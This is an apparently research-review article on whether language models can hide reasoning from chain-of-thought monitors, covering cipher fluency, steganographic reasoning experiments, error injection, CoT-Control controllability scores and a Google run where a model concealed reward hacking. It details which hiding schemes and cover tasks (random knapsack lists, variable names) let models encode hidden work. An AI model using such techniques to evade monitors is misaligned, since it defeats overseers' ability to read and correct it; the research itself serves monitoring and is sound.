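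GPT-4's accuracy at decoding shift ciphers fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and recovered towards 25. The fall and recovery suggest that GPT-4 really does count through the alphabet, in either direction, but makes mistakes. A shift of 25 can be undone by moving one letter forward, so a shift of k takes only the smaller of k and 26 − k steps, and each step can introduce an error. A shift of 13 takes the most steps, so the jump in accuracy there suggests that GPT-4 had memorized that shift.

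GPT-4's answers often didn't follow from its written working. With rot13, it got 70 of 100 common words right but only 26 of 100 nonsense words, such as "xcbrouw". The letters it wrote out spelled the correct word in 16 cases out of 100 in each group, so the entire gap arose at the last step, when it put its answer together. For 55 of the common words, it wrote at least one wrong letter and still gave the right word. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that it could also go straight from the rot13 word to the answer from memory. With a shift of 4, which is much rarer online, it gave the right answer after writing at least one wrong letter for 34 common words and one nonsense word.

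GPT-4 needed to write the letters down, even though they were unreliable. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to think of each letter but print an asterisk instead, it performed about as badly as it did with no working.

OpenAI then trained its o1 model specifically to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the 2023 tests on a preview version of o1. The model decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. Its error rate was about a sixth of that of GPT-4 answering directly on probable sentences, but still about three-fifths on improbable ones. It did worse on a shift of 12 than on a shift of 13, but only with the less probable sentences.

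OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but disclosed how many tokens it used. Even when o1 was almost equally accurate on a common and a rare cipher shift, it used far more tokens on the rare one. Token counts could therefore show progress after accuracy has reached its maximum. If later models solve the same rare shift with fewer and fewer reasoning tokens, they are getting closer to solving it without any.

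Other reasoning models also seem to depend less on how common a cipher is. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, the small reasoning model o4-mini did much better than the larger GPT-4o, especially on Atbash, which reverses the alphabet and is rarer online than alphabet shifts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, beat both, so reasoning training isn't the only way to improve.

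### Codes that models have never seen

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, propose shift ciphers as a test that models can't memorise, because testers can always encipher new text. New text rules out remembered answers, but a model that had memorised the 26-letter tables for all 25 shifts, 650 pairs in total, would pass without any general procedure.

A substitution cipher that scrambles the whole alphabet avoids this problem because it has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) trained a transformer on such ciphers with a new random key each time. The model learned to work out the key from pairs of plain and enciphered letters in the prompt. It often got letters right even when the prompt hadn't shown them, apparently by using English letter frequencies. A transformer can therefore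 learn a general procedure if its training requires one. Ordinary internet text requires much less, since a table for rot13 covers most of the shifted text a model will see.

Some evidence suggests that general-purpose models can decipher new codes too. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) replaced some of the tokens in a prompt's examples with unrelated ones, using two versions, only one of which was reversible. Six models all did better on the reversible version across four sets of tasks. The advantage was small, but mere tolerance of strange text wouldn't explain it, since that would have helped equally with both versions. An analysis of the models' internal activity also found signs that they were decoding the text. The result may not carry over to codes like rot13, because swapping whole tokens doesn't require a model to split them into letters.

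A model may also treat an unfamiliar code as a foreign language. In *Rashid*, GPT-5.1 failed to undo a letter substitution applied to Hindi, Turkish and other languages. When *Rashid* also supplied word meanings and example translations, GPT-5.1 translated by matching words, still without undoing the cipher. It averaged 36 on a translation score that runs from 0 to 100, compared with 61 when the same languages weren't enciphered. A model could likewise use an invented vocabulary to some extent without finding any rule behind it.

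### Comparing model generations

No one appears to have published results from the same test of encoding fluency on each new generation of models. The rot13 results of McCoy, Prabhakar and their colleagues come closest.

| Model | Text | Written working | Probable text | Improbable text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | Sentences | No | 21% | not compared here |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Sentences | No | 51% | 13% |
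| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Single words | Yes | 70% | 26% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | Sentences | Yes | 92% | 47% |

Only the first two rows measure fluency, and both models date from the same month. They show that the more capable model was better at rot13, but not how quickly the skill improved. The step from GPT-4 to o1-preview combines a newer model with written working, so the table can't separate their effects. McCoy and colleagues also put their test sentences online in 2023, so later models may have trained on them.

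Results from 2025 and 2026 don't extend the series. On *Base64Bench*, which didn't allow tools or written working, Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a newer model isn't always more fluent. Even the quick versions of chatbots passed Sweigart's rot13 test in April 2026, but that can't show progress either, because he sent one short, predictable message in the most common shift and DeepSeek's model wrote out its working. A model from 2023 might have passed with the same amount of working.

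Newer models can still favour plausible words over correct ones. A reader of *Base64Bench* gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a long, partly corrupted base64 message. The model recovered most of the text but turned "CTENIDAE", a family of spiders, into "CANDIDATE". This is a single example, but it is the same kind of mistake as turning "owl" into "own".

Safety filters make it harder to fill the gaps. When Sweigart sent his message to Claude Opus 4.6, a filter paused the chat. Anthropic's help page warns that base64 and other encoded text can trigger its filters. Refusals and filters also left gaps in *Base64Bench*. An outside tester may get no score for the models that matter most, and counting these refusals as wrong answers would make the models look less fluent than they are.

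These scattered results support the conclusion that models have improved on common ciphers and that writing out the steps helps them a great deal. In every comparison, they did worse on improbable text than on probable text. The results can't show how fast direct encoding is improving, or whether the strongest models of late 2026 can write a rare code without writing out the steps.

### The historical ciphers of autumn 2026

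The record of progress is much clearer for codebreaking with long written reasoning. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers. In early 2026 he noted on his blog, Cryptiana (2026), that AI had failed at a simple puzzle in which the numbers 5, 14, 9, 7, 13 and 1 gave the alphabet positions of the letters in "ENIGMA". The Straits Times reported that by October, people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list, nearly all within about a month. Some used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and others used Anthropic's models.

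The person directing the model may have very little to do. Tyson (2026), in *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours*, reports that Carter Church gave the model one image of the enciphered letter and one prompt. Church said he had to learn "very little" about codebreaking and that AI mostly adds "persistence". The letter was easier to decipher than its age might suggest. It had been ignored in an online archive, and Church explained that historians often leave such ciphers alone because the traditional methods work but take a lot of time.

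Newer models also seem to be better at solving ciphers, although the evidence is informal. A writer at Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, spent months asking leading models to solve an unsolved cipher and never got a verified solution. Claude Fable 5.1 then produced a solution to a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, according to *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026), a post on Schneier's blog, though others dispute the result. The model was free to choose which cipher to attempt, and the writer had told it to avoid ciphers that could support many plausible answers, so its success may partly reflect a good choice of problem.

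A short enciphered message can have several sensible readings. A scrambled alphabet has 26! possible keys, or about 88 bits of uncertainty, and the predictability of English removes roughly 3.2 bits per letter, so in theory it takes about 28 letters to determine a single reading. More complicated ciphers need more text. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data.

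The historian Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, argues that current models do best on problems where custom code helps and someone can clearly prove or disprove a solution. Many ciphers fit this description. A wrong key usually gives gibberish, so a model can try thousands of keys and keep the one that produces readable text.

Writing fluently in a code differs from codebreaking because the model knows the rule from the start, and the difficulty is applying it to every token without error. A model that stopped to check its conversions in plain text would expose what it was hiding. It could also choose its own cipher, so it would not need to break one. Codebreaking is more useful to a monitor, which might have to read a code it has never seen.

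## Reasoning inside encoded or disguised text

In rot13, "six times seven is forty-two" becomes "fvk gvzrf frira vf sbegl-gjb". To translate the sentence, a model needs only the spelling of each word and the table of letters, because the English already contains the answer. Suppose instead that the model is solving a problem in rot13 and has written "fvk gvzrf frira vf". To write the next token, it has to recognise two enciphered numbers, multiply them and start spelling the product in the cipher. A mistake also matters more here than in a translation, because later steps may use the product.

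Practice at reasoning in a cipher probably matters too. The internet has plenty of spoilers in rot13 but very little worked arithmetic, which may partly explain why Guo and colleagues' models reasoned badly in ciphers they could translate.

### Measuring uplift

A test of thinking in a code needs three accuracy scores on the same problems: with no written reasoning, with reasoning in the code, and with reasoning in plain English. Uplift is the accuracy with a given kind of written reasoning minus the accuracy with none. Dividing the uplift from the code by the uplift from plain English gives a normalised score:

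normalised uplift = (encoded − none) / (plain − none).

Suppose a model solves 40% of the problems with no written reasoning, 55% when it reasons in rot13 and 90% when it reasons in English. Rot13 gives an uplift of 15 percentage points and English gives 50, so the normalised uplift is 15/50, or 0.3. Another model scores 70%, 72% and 95% in the same conditions. It solves far more problems in rot13 than the first model, but its normalised uplift is only 2/25, or 0.08, because it solves nearly as many with no written reasoning. Normalised uplift is negative if a model does worse when it reasons in the code than with no written reasoning.

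Normalised uplift is unreliable when plain reasoning has little to add. When Schulz and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 an easy puzzle, it got 45 of 50 questions right with no written reasoning, which left room for an uplift of at most 10 percentage points. One more right answer would add 2 points, raising the normalised score by at least 0.2. When GPT-5.5 hid its working in an innocent-looking answer, 49 answers passed as innocent, and all 49 were correct. The difference is statistically significant, but it reflects only the five wrong answers GPT-5.5 gave without written reasoning.

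### Text that helps without carrying the reasoning

Even a large uplift doesn't prove that the reasoning is in the text. Each token gives a model another pass through its layers, and the model may be able to use these passes for computation that doesn't depend on what the tokens are. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 do better when told to reason in rhyme, short words or a small vocabulary than when they write no reasoning, even after a filter deletes the text that breaks the rule. But reasoning in numbers alone doesn't help on multi-step questions, where the models often give an intermediate number as their answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solves more school mathematics problems if it first writes a string of emojis, although the emojis seldom have any visible connection to the problem. The gain may come from the extra tokens or just from the instruction to reason.

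A reported case of hidden reasoning has a similar weakness. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* found that GPT-4.5 did slightly better on a tracking puzzle when it tried to hide its working in an unrelated answer, scoring about 75.5% with each of two hiding schemes and 72.1% without them. GPT-4.5 is no longer available, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the experiment on seven models of similar ability. They noticed that the hiding instructions also explained the puzzle more fully than the ordinary prompt. When they added that explanation to the ordinary prompt, six of the seven models improved by 3.6 to 8.3 points without hiding anything.

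Two models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5-nano, still did better with one of the schemes, by 5.3 and 3.7 points in a larger repeat. But their text didn't contain the working. Attempts to decode it recovered the hidden values no better than chance. Qwen3-235B also wrote roughly 4.5 sentences of the kind the scheme called for in each answer, whether it had 3 values to hide or 12.

Extra room to write didn't explain the advantage either. On the longest puzzles, Qwen3-235B got 58.3% right with the hiding instruction, 49.9% with the fuller ordinary prompt, and 48.6% with a prompt that asked for a complete ordinary answer before the solution and didn't mention hiding. Schulz and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that trying to encode something in every sentence made the models go through the puzzle one move at a time, even though the models never managed the encoding.

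An uplift therefore needs supporting evidence. In their main study, Schulz and colleagues use a puzzle that is hard to solve without writing out the reasoning, and they test whether tampering with the hidden text changes what the model writes next.

### The behaviours and the puzzles

Schulz and colleagues compared steganographic reasoning with the two simpler behaviours it seems to combine. In their test of steganographic reasoning, the model answers an ordinary request while solving an unrelated puzzle. It records the result of each step in some feature of the answer that doesn't affect the meaning, such as formatting, and gives the puzzle's solution on a final line. The experimenters remove this line before a monitor rates how suspicious the answer is.

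In steganographic messaging, the model writes the same kind of answer, but the prompt supplies the values, so the model has nothing to work out. In encoded reasoning, the model has no ordinary request to answer. It solves the puzzle and writes each step as a code word that looks meaningless. The model does all this in its visible answer, with its chain of thought switched off.

In one puzzle, the model tracks only the remainder of a running total after division by two or three. The other is the game with a ball under one of five cups, which has two moves. A rotation moves every cup one place along, with the last cup going to the front. A double swap swaps the first two cups with each other and the last two with each other. If the ball starts in the first place, a rotation followed by a double swap returns it there, while a double swap followed by a rotation takes it to the third place.

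Repeating and combining the two moves produces 60 different rearrangements, which form a group called A₅. A₅ is the smallest group that doesn't break down into parts in which order is irrelevant, which is why a transformer probably can't track the ball through a long sequence of moves without notes. The theory gives no definite result for ten moves, the number in most of the prompting tests, so a model might still manage those.

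### Prompting leading models

Schulz and colleagues first tried prompting alone. They gave eight models a description of a hiding scheme and two worked examples, then asked for ten hidden values. They tried several schemes that could work in any text and also let each model design its own. The test did not include Anthropic's Claude models because they often refused.

Several models could accurately pass on values they were given without arousing suspicion. Gemini 3.5 Flash recorded 87% of them correctly with one scheme, and its text looked almost entirely ordinary to the monitor. When the models had to compute the values themselves, essentially none was both accurate and inconspicuous. They usually got the first few values right and did no better than chance on the rest. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those first values silently and then wrote them down, which is only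 sending a message. To go further, a model would have to read its hidden notes back and continue from them.

The scores on the cup puzzle support this. No model solved it more often with disguised working than with none. Only GPT-5.5 gained from undisguised code words. It could pass on hidden messages from the description alone and learned encoded reasoning from a few examples, but even with five examples, steganographic reasoning did not improve its performance.

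The result changed when the cover task was the knapsack problem, in which the solver chooses items to pack, aiming for the highest total value within a weight limit. Schulz and colleagues asked the model for a list of random packing attempts, which gave it many arbitrary choices in which it could hide its work on another puzzle. The hidden puzzle was to keep track of a value of 0 or 1 through 24 steps.

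GPT-5.5 recorded the right value at every step and gave the right final answer 92% of the time. Without written reasoning, it scored 46%, which is about chance. The uplift was therefore 46 points out of a possible 54. The other eight models, which this time included Claude Sonnet 5, fell to chance accuracy, most within a few steps. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B stayed above chance the longest, until about halfway through the steps.

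### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, an online research post, describes how this could produce hidden reasoning by accident. If the reward has a flaw that the model can exploit, a monitor penalises any exploitation it notices, and the exploit is too complicated to plan without writing out the steps, the model might earn the most by planning it in text that looks harmless. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* reports a simpler case already seen in experiments, in which models penalised for certain strings of text replaced them with others and went on solving the problem in the same way.

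Schulz and colleagues gave their model far more help in hiding its reasoning than it would have if it learned to do so by accident. They told Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, which hiding scheme to use, rewarded it for each value it recorded correctly, and penalized it for looking suspicious. The puzzle had only five steps, each with a value of 0 or 1.

Qwen learned encoded reasoning almost at once and messaging in about a hundred training steps, with near-perfect accuracy in both. Its accuracy on steganographic reasoning stalled at 69% after 760 steps. A model that got the first two values right and guessed the other three, with a 50% chance on each, would average 70%. The accuracy for each value fits this pattern fairly well, since the first was always right and those from the third onwards were close to chance. The deduction for suspiciousness doesn't explain why Qwen did worse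 here than in messaging, because it applied equally to both tasks.

The hiding scheme could have been a poor fit for the model, so Schulz and colleagues also let the model invent its own. It reached 98% on encoded reasoning within 100 training steps and 99% on messaging within 140, but it stayed between 54% and 59% on steganographic reasoning up to step 280. Getting one of the ten hidden values right and guessing the rest would give 55%.

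On the knapsack problem, by contrast, the same model went from guessing to 100% accuracy in about twenty training steps, with nine hidden values, and its text became less suspicious as it learned. Here too the reward covered every hidden value, whereas real-world training would reward only a correct final result. When Schulz and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned nothing within 40 steps, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B got every final answer right by step 30. It had also learned to record all the intermediate values because doing so helped it reach the right answer, even though the recording itself earned no reward.

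The larger model still had help from the prompt, which described the encoding, so the model only had to discover that using it was beneficial. The model also hid the record poorly. The monitor's suspicion score averaged 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where Schulz and colleagues count 3 or less as covert. The score had fallen to about 4 when training stopped and was still falling.

### Fine-tuning on worked examples

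A model can fail to learn a behaviour through reinforcement learning because it never happens to try it, even if it could carry it out. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem by training the model on finished examples in which a program has already hidden the correct values. Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned six open models this way, with 30 billion to 975 billion parameters. They counted a behaviour as learned when a model recorded at least 95% of the values correctly.

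All six learned encoded reasoning within 200 training steps. The table gives the number of steps they needed for the other two behaviours.

| Model | Messaging, running total | Steganographic reasoning, running total | Messaging, cups | Steganographic reasoning, cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
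| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not by 21,000 | 1,900 | not by 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not by 2,000 | not run | not run |

Models learned steganographic reasoning in six of the eleven runs, taking between 2.4 and 20 times as many steps as they took to learn messaging. So most of the models could acquire the skill, given enough correct examples. The failures follow no obvious pattern. For example, gpt-oss-120B learned the cup puzzle, which is harder in theory, but not the running total.

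Schulz and colleagues interpret the failure of Inkling, the largest model, as a sign that the difficulty persists at larger scale. This evidence seems weak because they stopped training Inkling after twice as many steps as it had needed for messaging, and no model had succeeded on either puzzle that early. They stopped the Qwen run on the cups at the same point. Qwen needed 20 times as many steps for the running total as for messaging, so it might well have learned the cups with more training.

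Qwen also learned this skill suddenly. Until step 4,300, it never got all nine values of a running total right in a single answer. The share of fully correct answers stayed below 10% until about step 9,500 and was above 90% about 900 steps later. Part of the jump comes from requiring all nine values to be right, which makes progress look more sudden, as exact match does with long base64 strings. Accuracy on individual values rose slowly for thousands of steps before the jump, so it would have given an earlier warning than the share of fully correct answers.

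### Tampering with the hidden notes

A model could record every value correctly without using the record, by working out each value silently from the original puzzle. To test for this, Schulz and colleagues used error injection, which means changing one value in the model's hidden notes and letting it continue.

Suppose the puzzle is to add 2, 2, 1 and 1, keeping the remainder after dividing by three. The correct notes are 2, 1, 2, 0. The experimenters change the second value from 1 to 2. If the model relies on its notes, it will add the next 1 to the incorrect 2 and write 0, then 1. If it works from the original numbers instead, it will still write 2, then 0.

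The two models that had learned the knapsack version through reinforcement learning mostly relied on their notes, carrying the error forward in 84% and 71% of the later values. Qwen fine-tuned on the running total relied on its notes more when the error came later. Only 2.5% of the later values followed an error in the first value, compared with 45% for an error in the fourth value and between 80% and 95% for errors after that. Apparently Qwen could keep a total of three or four numbers silently and needed its notes for anything longer. The models that failed under prompting and reinforcement learning also got only the first few values right, which suggests roughly the same limit.

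Other models gave messier results. Nemotron-3-Super learned the same running total to 95% accuracy, but it returned to the true values 43% of the time and followed the error 28% of the time. Inkling-Small, with the same training, followed the error 53% of the time and returned to the true values 24% of the time. On the cup puzzle, gpt-oss-120B and Inkling-Small followed the error more than twice as often as they corrected it, but many of their later values matched neither the error nor the true values. Two models can therefore have equally accurate notes but depend on them to very different degrees.

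Error injection also has a limitation, because altering a note puts a model in a situation unlike its training. The test therefore shows only which source the model follows when its notes and its silent calculation disagree, and the model may combine the two when they agree. Schulz and colleagues call the evidence good but not conclusive. They also noticed that models sometimes left out one value and shifted all later values by one place, which looks more like losing track of a position in a sequence than calculating each answer separately.

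### Several jobs in one pass

Surprisingly, models learn messaging and encoded reasoning easily but struggle to combine them in steganographic reasoning. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from how much a model must do in a single forward pass, the one run through its layers that produces a token. In messaging, it already has the value and must hide it while writing a sensible answer. In encoded reasoning, it reads the last value, works out the next and writes that in code, with no other text to produce. Steganographic reasoning requires it to read, calculate, encode and write the sensible answer all at once.

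*NEST*, a study that tested 34 models by prompting, describes the task in much the same way, as computing an intermediate result and fitting it into a coherent answer to an unrelated question in one pass. If doing both at once is the obstacle, the knapsack problem is easier because it removes one of the jobs. The packing attempts are supposed to be random, so the model can pick whichever option encodes the value and still produce a valid attempt. It then doesn't have to think about the cover task when choosing the tokens that carry hidden values, which makes the exercise much like encoded reasoning.

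This is still a hypothesis. Schulz and colleagues didn't design their experiments to test it, and the knapsack problem also differs from the other cover tasks in other ways. For example, its text is repetitive, which may help a model keep its place. Comparing covers that are equally repetitive but leave different amounts of free choice could test the hypothesis. If it is right, a model that can do more work in each pass should find steganographic reasoning easier, so silent ability would matter for hidden reasoning even when the model also writes notes.

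Arbitrary choices are common outside the laboratory too. An agent that writes software has to name variables, and usually many names would work. Schulz and colleagues think monitors should watch choices like these especially closely. Their negative results on ordinary prose may therefore be less reassuring for long coding sessions.

### From the separate skills to the combination

A test of base64 or rot13 measures only part of what steganographic reasoning requires. In the fine-tuning results, even how quickly a model learned messaging didn't reliably predict how quickly it learned steganographic reasoning. On the running total, Qwen learned messaging fastest of the six models, in 500 steps, but was the slowest of the three that learned steganographic reasoning. Inkling-Small took more than twice as long as Qwen to learn messaging, but less than a third as long to learn steganographic reasoning.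 Six models are too few to establish a pattern, and on the cup puzzle Inkling-Small was the quickest at both.

Schulz and colleagues' results don't rule out that leading models can reason in disguised text, because they tested those models only by prompting, the weakest of their three methods. They applied the other two, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, only to models below the frontier because they couldn't afford larger training runs. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the prompting tests, was the only one to succeed on the knapsack problem. The larger Qwen model also succeeded where the smaller one failed when only the final answer earned a reward. Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, is a counterexample to a simple rule that larger models do better, but a weak one because its training was short.

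In some ways the experiments made the skill easier to learn than it would be in practice, because the models had explicit instructions and the puzzles were much simpler than planning an escape from a server. But there could be a hiding scheme that works in any text and is as easy to learn as the knapsack one. Schulz and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because their models had the chance to invent such a scheme and didn't. However, the models that trained on their own schemes were small, and a stronger model might find a scheme they missed.

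Fine-tuning a model until it succeeds takes a lot of compute, and a failure may only mean that the training was too short. *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (Shiromani and three co-authors, December 2026) proposes looking for indirect signs of the skill instead. Transfer learning is the effect that training on one task has on a model's performance at another, much as learning Spanish makes Italian easier. In principle, such effects could reveal a skill that a model doesn't show when prompted. The two tasks would have to be chosen carefully, because if both used the same format, practice with the format could speed up learning even in a model that couldn't reason in disguised text.

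## Controlling written reasoning on instruction

To evade a CoT monitor, a model would have to use its code in the chain of thought. Schulz and colleagues tested the use of codes in the visible answer, but models usually follow instructions far less well in their chains of thought. A model asked to reply in rot13 might work out its reply in plain English, which the monitor could read, and then write the answer in faultless rot13.

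Training probably explains much of this difference. Graders score a model's answers, so the model learns to answer in French, in bullet points or in under a hundred words when asked. Developers mostly don't grade the chain of thought, so training reinforces whatever reasoning leads to good answers and gives the model little incentive to learn to reason in French on request.

This gap could make encoding fluency a misleading warning. Suppose a model can write a page of rot13 without a mistake 80% of the time, but follows instructions about its chain of thought only 10% of the time. If the two abilities are independent, it will write a correct page of rot13 in its chain of thought 8% of the time. Perfect fluency would raise this only to 10%. If the model instead followed those instructions 60% of the time, with the same 80% fluency, the figure would rise to 48%, and a tester who tracked only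 fluency would miss the increase.

### The CoT-Control tests

CoT-Control is an open-source set of more than 13,000 tasks for measuring how well models follow instructions about their chains of thought. Each task combines a problem from one of five existing benchmarks with one instruction, such as avoiding certain words relevant to the problem, writing only in lowercase, or adding a given word to every sentence. Three of the benchmarks, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), contain hard academic questions. BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs to fix. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported CoT-Control results for 13 reasoning models.

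For example, a model might have to explain why a patient's blood doesn't clot without using the word "platelet" in its reasoning, though it could still use the word in its answer. The controllability score is the share of chains of thought that comply with the instruction.

Compliance rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models controlled their final answers much better than their reasoning. They evidently understood the instructions, because they often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule, but they kept breaking it.

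OpenAI doesn't know why control was so low. The cause may be habit, with a model that has reasoned in one style through most of its training reverting to it. Another possibility is that the chain of thought serves as working memory, and a rule about its form may interfere with the reasoning, as ciphers did in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Interference can't be the whole explanation, because writing in lowercase should hardly make a problem harder. If habit is the main cause, the low scores are less reassuring than they look, since further training could change the habit.

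### Size, length and reinforcement learning

In two families of open models, OpenAI found that larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning than smaller ones, though the effect tapered off at larger sizes. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer, and reinforcement learning also reduced it. The controllability score of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, a small open model trained on mathematics problems, fell by more than 90% during training.

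Longer reasoning may score lower partly because it has more chances for a slip, as with exact matches on long strings. If one slip fails the whole chain of thought and slips are independent, doubling the length squares the share that comply, so a score of 10% would fall to 1%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics often makes models reason at greater length, so OLMo's tenfold fall could reflect longer reasoning as well as any real loss of control.

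This arithmetic is only a rough guide because slips aren't independent. A model that notices it has broken a rule and carries on regardless has gone back to its usual way of writing, rather than made an isolated mistake. A longer chain of thought gives it more chances to revert in this way.

OpenAI also tested whether models would control their chains of thought more if they had a reason to. In one condition it told them that someone was monitoring this reasoning, and in another that it was evaluating their control. Compliance rose slightly but noticeably. An automated search for better prompts raised scores on the instructions used in the search, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction, such as leaving out the spaces between words. The search seems to have found tricks for particular rules rather than a general method of control. But a model trying to evade a monitor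 would need only one trick that worked, so an average over many kinds of instruction could understate the danger.

### Why OpenAI calls it a canary

Reasoning in lowercase is harmless in itself, but it requires a model to shape its reasoning on purpose, which a model would also need to do to keep an incriminating plan out of its chain of thought. Most models in March could hardly control their reasoning this way, so a rising score could alert developers before any model used this control to hide something. GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first model for which OpenAI promised to include the score in the system card, the safety report it publishes with a new model.

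OpenAI acknowledges that the test has limits. Ideally, testers would take a model that had developed a harmful goal of its own and see whether it could keep that goal out of its reasoning. CoT-Control uses a user's instruction in place of the model's own motive. A model with such a motive might try harder than one told to add a word to every sentence, or it might never think of hiding anything. Models also control some features of their reasoning better than others, and the test covers only a few, so it could overestimate or underestimate their overall control.

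A low score doesn't guarantee that a monitor can see what a model is doing, either. A model that is bad at following instructions about its reasoning may still learn to leave things out of its chain of thought if training puts direct pressure on the content. Google saw an effect of this kind in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. The results concern reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring to earn a reward without doing the task properly.

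As Google trained on the chain of thought, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words about hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of cases in which the model said nothing about the hack rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the chain of thought hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so training on the chain of thought seems to have caused the drop. The model became harder to monitor without being instructed to or using a code, and neither CoT-Control nor a test of encoding fluency is designed to detect this kind of change.

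### How the scores rose during 2026

By September 2026, at least one leading model could control its written reasoning much better than the models in the March study. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a news site, reports controllability scores of 16.1% for Sol, barely above the best model in the March study, and 60.9% for Astra.

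If slips are independent, a rise from 16.1% to 60.9% requires the expected number of slips per chain of thought to fall to about 27% of its earlier value. Astra could achieve this by slipping about a quarter as often per sentence, or by writing about a quarter as many sentences. The second possibility is worth checking because Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. Comparing chains of thought of equal length would help show how much of the rise comes from greater control rather than shorter reasoning.

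OpenAI has said that it does not directly optimise the chains of thought of its frontier models. If it kept to this policy with Astra, the score rose without any training aimed at the chain of thought. In its November 2026 study, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability, which could explain the rise. OpenAI concludes from this and its results on unwritten reasoning that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

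The finding about reinforcement learning and the OLMo result can both be true, although they seem to conflict. A small model that trains only on mathematics is not rewarded for following rules about the form of its reasoning, and it may drift further into its own style. A model that trains on a wide range of tasks, many with detailed instructions, may get better at following instructions in general, and some of this could carry over to its chain of thought. Model-generated data that includes reasoning in many styles could have a similar effect, by teaching the model that reasoning can take different forms. These are only possible explanations, but they show why the March result for one small model was a poor basis for predicting that more training would keep control low.

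The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in December 2026 from its pre-release tests of models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

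In one experiment, the institute told models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). The institute limits this finding to tests with explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

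The trouble with very long reasoning fits the March result. If Astra complies on 60.9% of chains of thought of a certain length, then at the same rate of slips it would comply on only about 0.7% of those ten times as long. This gives some protection on the longest tasks, where a single careless sentence could reveal a plan. But the protection is weaker than the 0.7% figure implies, because a model hiding a plan doesn't have to control every sentence, as it does when following a rule about lowercase. It has to be careful only where its reasoning touches on the plan, which in a long programming job might be a few sentences among thousands.

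The rise also did not come simply from newer models gaining control that older ones lacked. Cheng pointed out in October 2026 that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out before CoT-Control existed, still had more control over its chain of thought than any current model. He said that Gemini models in general, even weaker ones, have more control than OpenAI's. Another forum user, Rauno Arike, replied that Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to be an outlier in other ways too.

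If Cheng is right, the March finding that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought was not true of every leading model even then. The differences between developers also suggest that this control depends heavily on training methods and that a model's general ability predicts it poorly. A low score for one company's model is therefore weak evidence about another's, so each developer would need to test its own models.

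### Comparison with encoding fluency

Encoding fluency and CoT controllability cover almost entirely different parts of the path from knowing a code to evading a monitor.

| Step | Encoding fluency | CoT controllability |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Tested | Not tested |
| Write the code | Tested | Not tested |
| Compute in the code | Not tested | Tested only in part, since the model has a problem to solve while following the rule |
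| Make the text look innocent | Not tested | Tested only in part, through instructions to avoid certain words |
| Do this in the chain of thought | Not tested | Tested, for simple rules |
| Get past the monitor | Not tested | Not tested |

A model's ability to control its written reasoning is more closely tied to evasion than its fluency in ciphers is. A model that can keep certain words or facts out of its reasoning may be able to mislead a monitor without using a code.

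A high controllability score doesn't show that a model can reason well under the constraint. A model could follow a rule perfectly by writing almost nothing and still get the problem wrong, or it could solve the problem without writing out its reasoning and fill its chain of thought with harmless remarks. To tell these cases apart, testers would also need to measure uplift when the model reasons under the rule instead of in code.

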